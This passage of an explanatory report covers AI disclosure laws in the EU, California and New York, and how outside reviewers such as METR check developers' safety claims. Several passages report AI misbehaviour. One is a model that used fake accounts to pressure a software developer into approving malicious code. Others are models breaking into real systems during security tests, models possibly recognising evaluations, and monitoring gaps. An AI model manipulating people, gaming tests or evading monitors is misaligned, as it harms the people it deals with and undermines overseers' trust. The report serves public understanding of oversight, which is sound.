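A developer that publishes information voluntarily can stop at any time, as AI21 Labs did with its training compute. The European Union, California and New York have made some disclosures compulsory. The American laws focus on catastrophes, and the European rules that would be most useful to a hospital or bank do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Published claims can also be false, so how far they can be trusted depends largely on who checks them and on what terms.

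### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to keep a technical file and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The file covers the model's design, the origin of its training data, its test results and the computing power used to train it, so European regulators can already obtain the figure that Ritchie and her colleagues want developers to publish. Developers must also document the model's abilities and limits for companies that build it into their own products, and publish a summary of the training data.

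The European Commission's template for that summary has fields for the names of large public datasets and for the top 10 per cent of web domains the developer copied from, ranked by amount of content. A newspaper could use the domain list to see whether its website was a major source. The template has no field for the number of test questions in the data, so a hospital still can't tell whether contamination has inflated a benchmark score.

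Many adopters get nothing directly from Article 53. A bank that builds its own loan assistant on a model has a right to the documentation, but when a hospital buys a finished assistant, the documentation goes to the software company that made it. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the technical file or the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training calculations. The largest K2-Horizon model took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ in its first two stages, less than a quarter of that threshold, by the rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per training token. Adopters of open models of this size may therefore have to rely on whatever the developer chooses to publish.

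A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a standard form for the documentation. Signatories also agree to answer requests for more information from companies building on their models, normally within 14 days. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it meets its duties. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine developers for breaches until 2 August 2026.

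Article 13 of the EU AI Act comes closest to what an adopter needs. It covers uses classed as high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness, hiring staff and deciding who gets public benefits. The supplier must give the deployer instructions that state the system's accuracy in testing and its expected accuracy in use. They must also describe when the system could cause harm and what human supervision it needs. A benefits office could use this information to decide which cases its staff should handle, although the accuracy figure would still come from the supplier's own tests.

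These instructions are not yet compulsory. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for the listed uses, including credit, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law apply from 2 August 2028. Summarising a patient's letters is not on the list, though software that counts as a medical device may fall under the 2028 deadline.

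Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required suppliers of chatbots to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, and anyone who uses AI to produce a deepfake must usually label it. Developers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet this marking requirement (Lewis Silkin, 2026), but the Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the other notices got no such extension. A patient who reads an Article 50 notice does not learn from it how often the system is wrong.

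### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Their release reports must summarise their risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

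The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The harm must arise in certain ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If a model misread a dose and one patient died, the developer would normally not have to report it. Under the European rules due in December 2027, a single death can be a serious incident, and an organisation using a high-risk system will have to report such incidents to the supplier and the authorities. Developers would then hear about some failures that deployers currently have no particular reason to report.

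New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Act mainly requires developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that lawmakers adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to write rules and enforce the Act. The department could therefore ask developers for more without a new statute.

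*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. After discovering an incident, a developer will have three days to inform New York but more than two weeks to inform California.

| Law | Who receives the information | What they receive | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models (Article 53) | AI Office, companies building on the model, the public | Technical file, documentation of abilities and limits, training-data summary | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for older ones | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
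| EU, high-risk systems (Article 13) | Deployers | Instructions with accuracy, known risks and supervision needed | December 2027 or August 2028 | As above |
| EU, notices (Article 50) | Users and the public | Notice that they are dealing with AI, marks on generated content | August 2026, with marking of older systems by December 2026 | As above |
| California, SB 53 | The public, Office of Emergency Services | Framework, release reports, incident reports | In force since January 2026, incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | $1 million per violation |
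| New York, RAISE Act | The public, Department of Financial Services | Framework, filed disclosures, incident reports | January 2027, incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Early disputes and federal proposals

California lets large developers write their own frameworks and penalises developers that break them, so a cautious company has a reason to promise little. Critics accuse Anthropic of doing this. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the company had created a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary safety policy, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, because a company that can't revise its procedures may end up following outdated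 ones. But the company is then legally bound only by the weaker document.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said that the safeguards applied only in narrower circumstances. Ambiguous wording makes even a published framework hard to enforce.

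A federal executive order of 11 December 2025 directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not repeal any state law, so developers must still comply with these laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

Congress is considering three major AI proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE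 AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Anthropic also drafted a bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz writes that it resembled the FRONTIER Act, with some provisions tougher and others softer. He doubts that it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. This matters to adopters because a federal law that replaced SB 53 with weaker duties could leave a bank, for example, with less information than it can get now.

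In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This is not law either. Anthropic has estimated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI development work, but outsiders can't check the figure, and other companies may count differently. If AI does more of the work, models may improve faster than governments expect, and fewer people at the developer may understand how a particular model was made. A hospital would be affected only indirectly, by having to test updates more often.

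### What makes a disclosure believable

A developer's statement is easier to believe if the developer would lose more by lying than it could gain. Suppose a false safety claim would bring a company $20 million in extra sales. If the only consequence were a $1 million penalty, the company would profit from lying even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's maximum fine for a company with revenue of $50 billion is $1.5 billion, so lying would stop being profitable once the chance of being caught and fined that much exceeded about 1.3 per cent. Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the company's losses, but the actual fine could be far below the maximum. A penalty of any size deters lying only if someone is likely enough to discover the lie.

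A company's embarrassing admissions deserve more belief than its praise of its own product. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes two such admissions in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The company disclosed that its filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 11 months and 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded a verdict from its February report. Anthropic had little reason to invent this. But the downgrade also means that the February verdict was too favourable, and nobody who read it at the time could have known.

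The prospect of an outside check can improve a company's own work. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling material for the evaluation group METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have done so without having to prepare evidence for METR.

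### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most revealing published check of a developer's safety claims concerns the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was low based on several linked claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be "mitigated", meaning prevented or reduced. It claimed only that mitigation was "somewhat likely" for unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. The report also contains a review by Claude, which can't count as an outside check.

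METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included passages withheld from the public, and did not investigate the company's systems. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

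METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. METR based this mainly on the models being unable to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on alignment training keeping them from trying, or on safeguards stopping them.

That makes the reassurance temporary. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 30 per cent chance that it would try if it could, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then get past the safeguards. The risk of catastrophe is the product of the three, 0.75 per cent. If a later model has an 80 per cent chance of being capable, the risk rises to 12 per cent, even though its training and safeguards are no worse. A low risk in July is therefore weak evidence about a more capable model in December.

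METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind the assessment would detect a higher risk. This is compatible with agreeing that the risk was low, just as a doctor may judge from a patient's age that cancer is unlikely even when the scan is too blurred to tell. Readers learn little from a favourable result if the same methods would have produced one for a dangerous model.

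Anthropic also withheld some examples from the public report, and these examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for this, since describing what monitoring misses could help an attacker. But it could still have said publicly that the examples made the monitoring look worse.

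METR had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had based part of the argument on a staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged the survey too small and too crudely worded to show much, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported the conclusion. An outside reviewer's reasons for agreeing therefore matter as well as its verdict.

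### Who does the checking, and on whose terms

METR's access has varied widely. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and an interview, along with ten business days of its own tests. It also had ten business days to test Opus 5.5. For that model, METR (2026) stated that its work was unpaid, that Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it, and that it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own policies. A bank that sees "tested by METR" in a system card should not assume that METR checked the claims the bank cares about.

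On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR, a third-party evaluator. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential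 information that could speed up rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, describe the kinds of evidence that were missing and say whether its findings depended on it. Readers therefore know more about what was withheld, but they have to trust METR's judgment of that evidence.

| Form of check | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Models and safeguards, often by agreement with the developer | Public funding, but may need the developer's cooperation | Can publish, although it may keep security findings secret |
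| Paid auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The developer chooses and pays the auditor | Often needs the developer's consent |
| METR's tests before release | About ten business days with the model, plus company information | Unpaid, but Anthropic grants the access | Anthropic could edit the summary |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Close to that of an employee | Anthropic can end the arrangement | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
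| Outside researchers | The public product, or the weights of an open model | Usually strong, unless a rival employs them | Usually free to publish |
| Incident database | Reports from the press, users or companies | Usually strong | Free to publish, if anyone reports the incident |

In an outside evaluation run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute published a report on the incident. It and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. An adopter can't tell which explanation is right from the test scores alone,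 and the scores are reassuring only if the improvement came from training.

Outside researchers can find problems that no official tester thought to examine. Users reading the Fable 5 system card, for example, exposed the hidden restriction on AI development. But researchers studying a closed model can only send it questions and cannot inspect its training data or filters. Incident databases depend on someone noticing a failure and reporting it. A model with 40 harmful errors in a database may be safer than one with 10 if hospitals used it a hundred times as often. The records are most useful for finding kinds of failure to test for.

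### Cost, capture and false assurance

Compulsory disclosure costs money, which a company with a large legal department can afford more easily than a new competitor can. California and New York reduce this problem by imposing the heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. Much of the information already exists, since a developer that tests a model before release only has to write up the results. Checking the results takes longer, but if no central body does it, adopters have to. If 500 hospitals each spend a month looking for the same fault, a single published finding could spare most of them that search.

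The objection about capture is harder to answer. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the people it assesses, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

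METR has since published an unfavourable judgement of Anthropic's evidence under terms that allowed the company to suppress it, which counts against the strongest version of this charge. But an honest reviewer can still depend on the company's goodwill, and it may soften a finding unprompted if it expects to lose access over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and a bank cannot make them leave. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would come closer to that model, although officials can also become too friendly with the companies they supervise. Publishing the terms of access, as METR does, at least lets readers see how much the developer controlled.

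Cotra criticises the lack of settled ways to measure the risks, which limits auditors too. Developers report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at those tests. An auditor could therefore confirm every figure in a developer's report even if the model were dangerous.

Auditors can avoid some false assurance by confirming only what they are able to check. They can establish whether a filter was running on a given date, whether a developer tested the version it sells, and whether the developer reported all its results. These facts matter to a bank even if nobody can yet measure a model's intentions. For the larger risks, METR's practice of separating its best guess from the strength of the evidence is better than a certificate.
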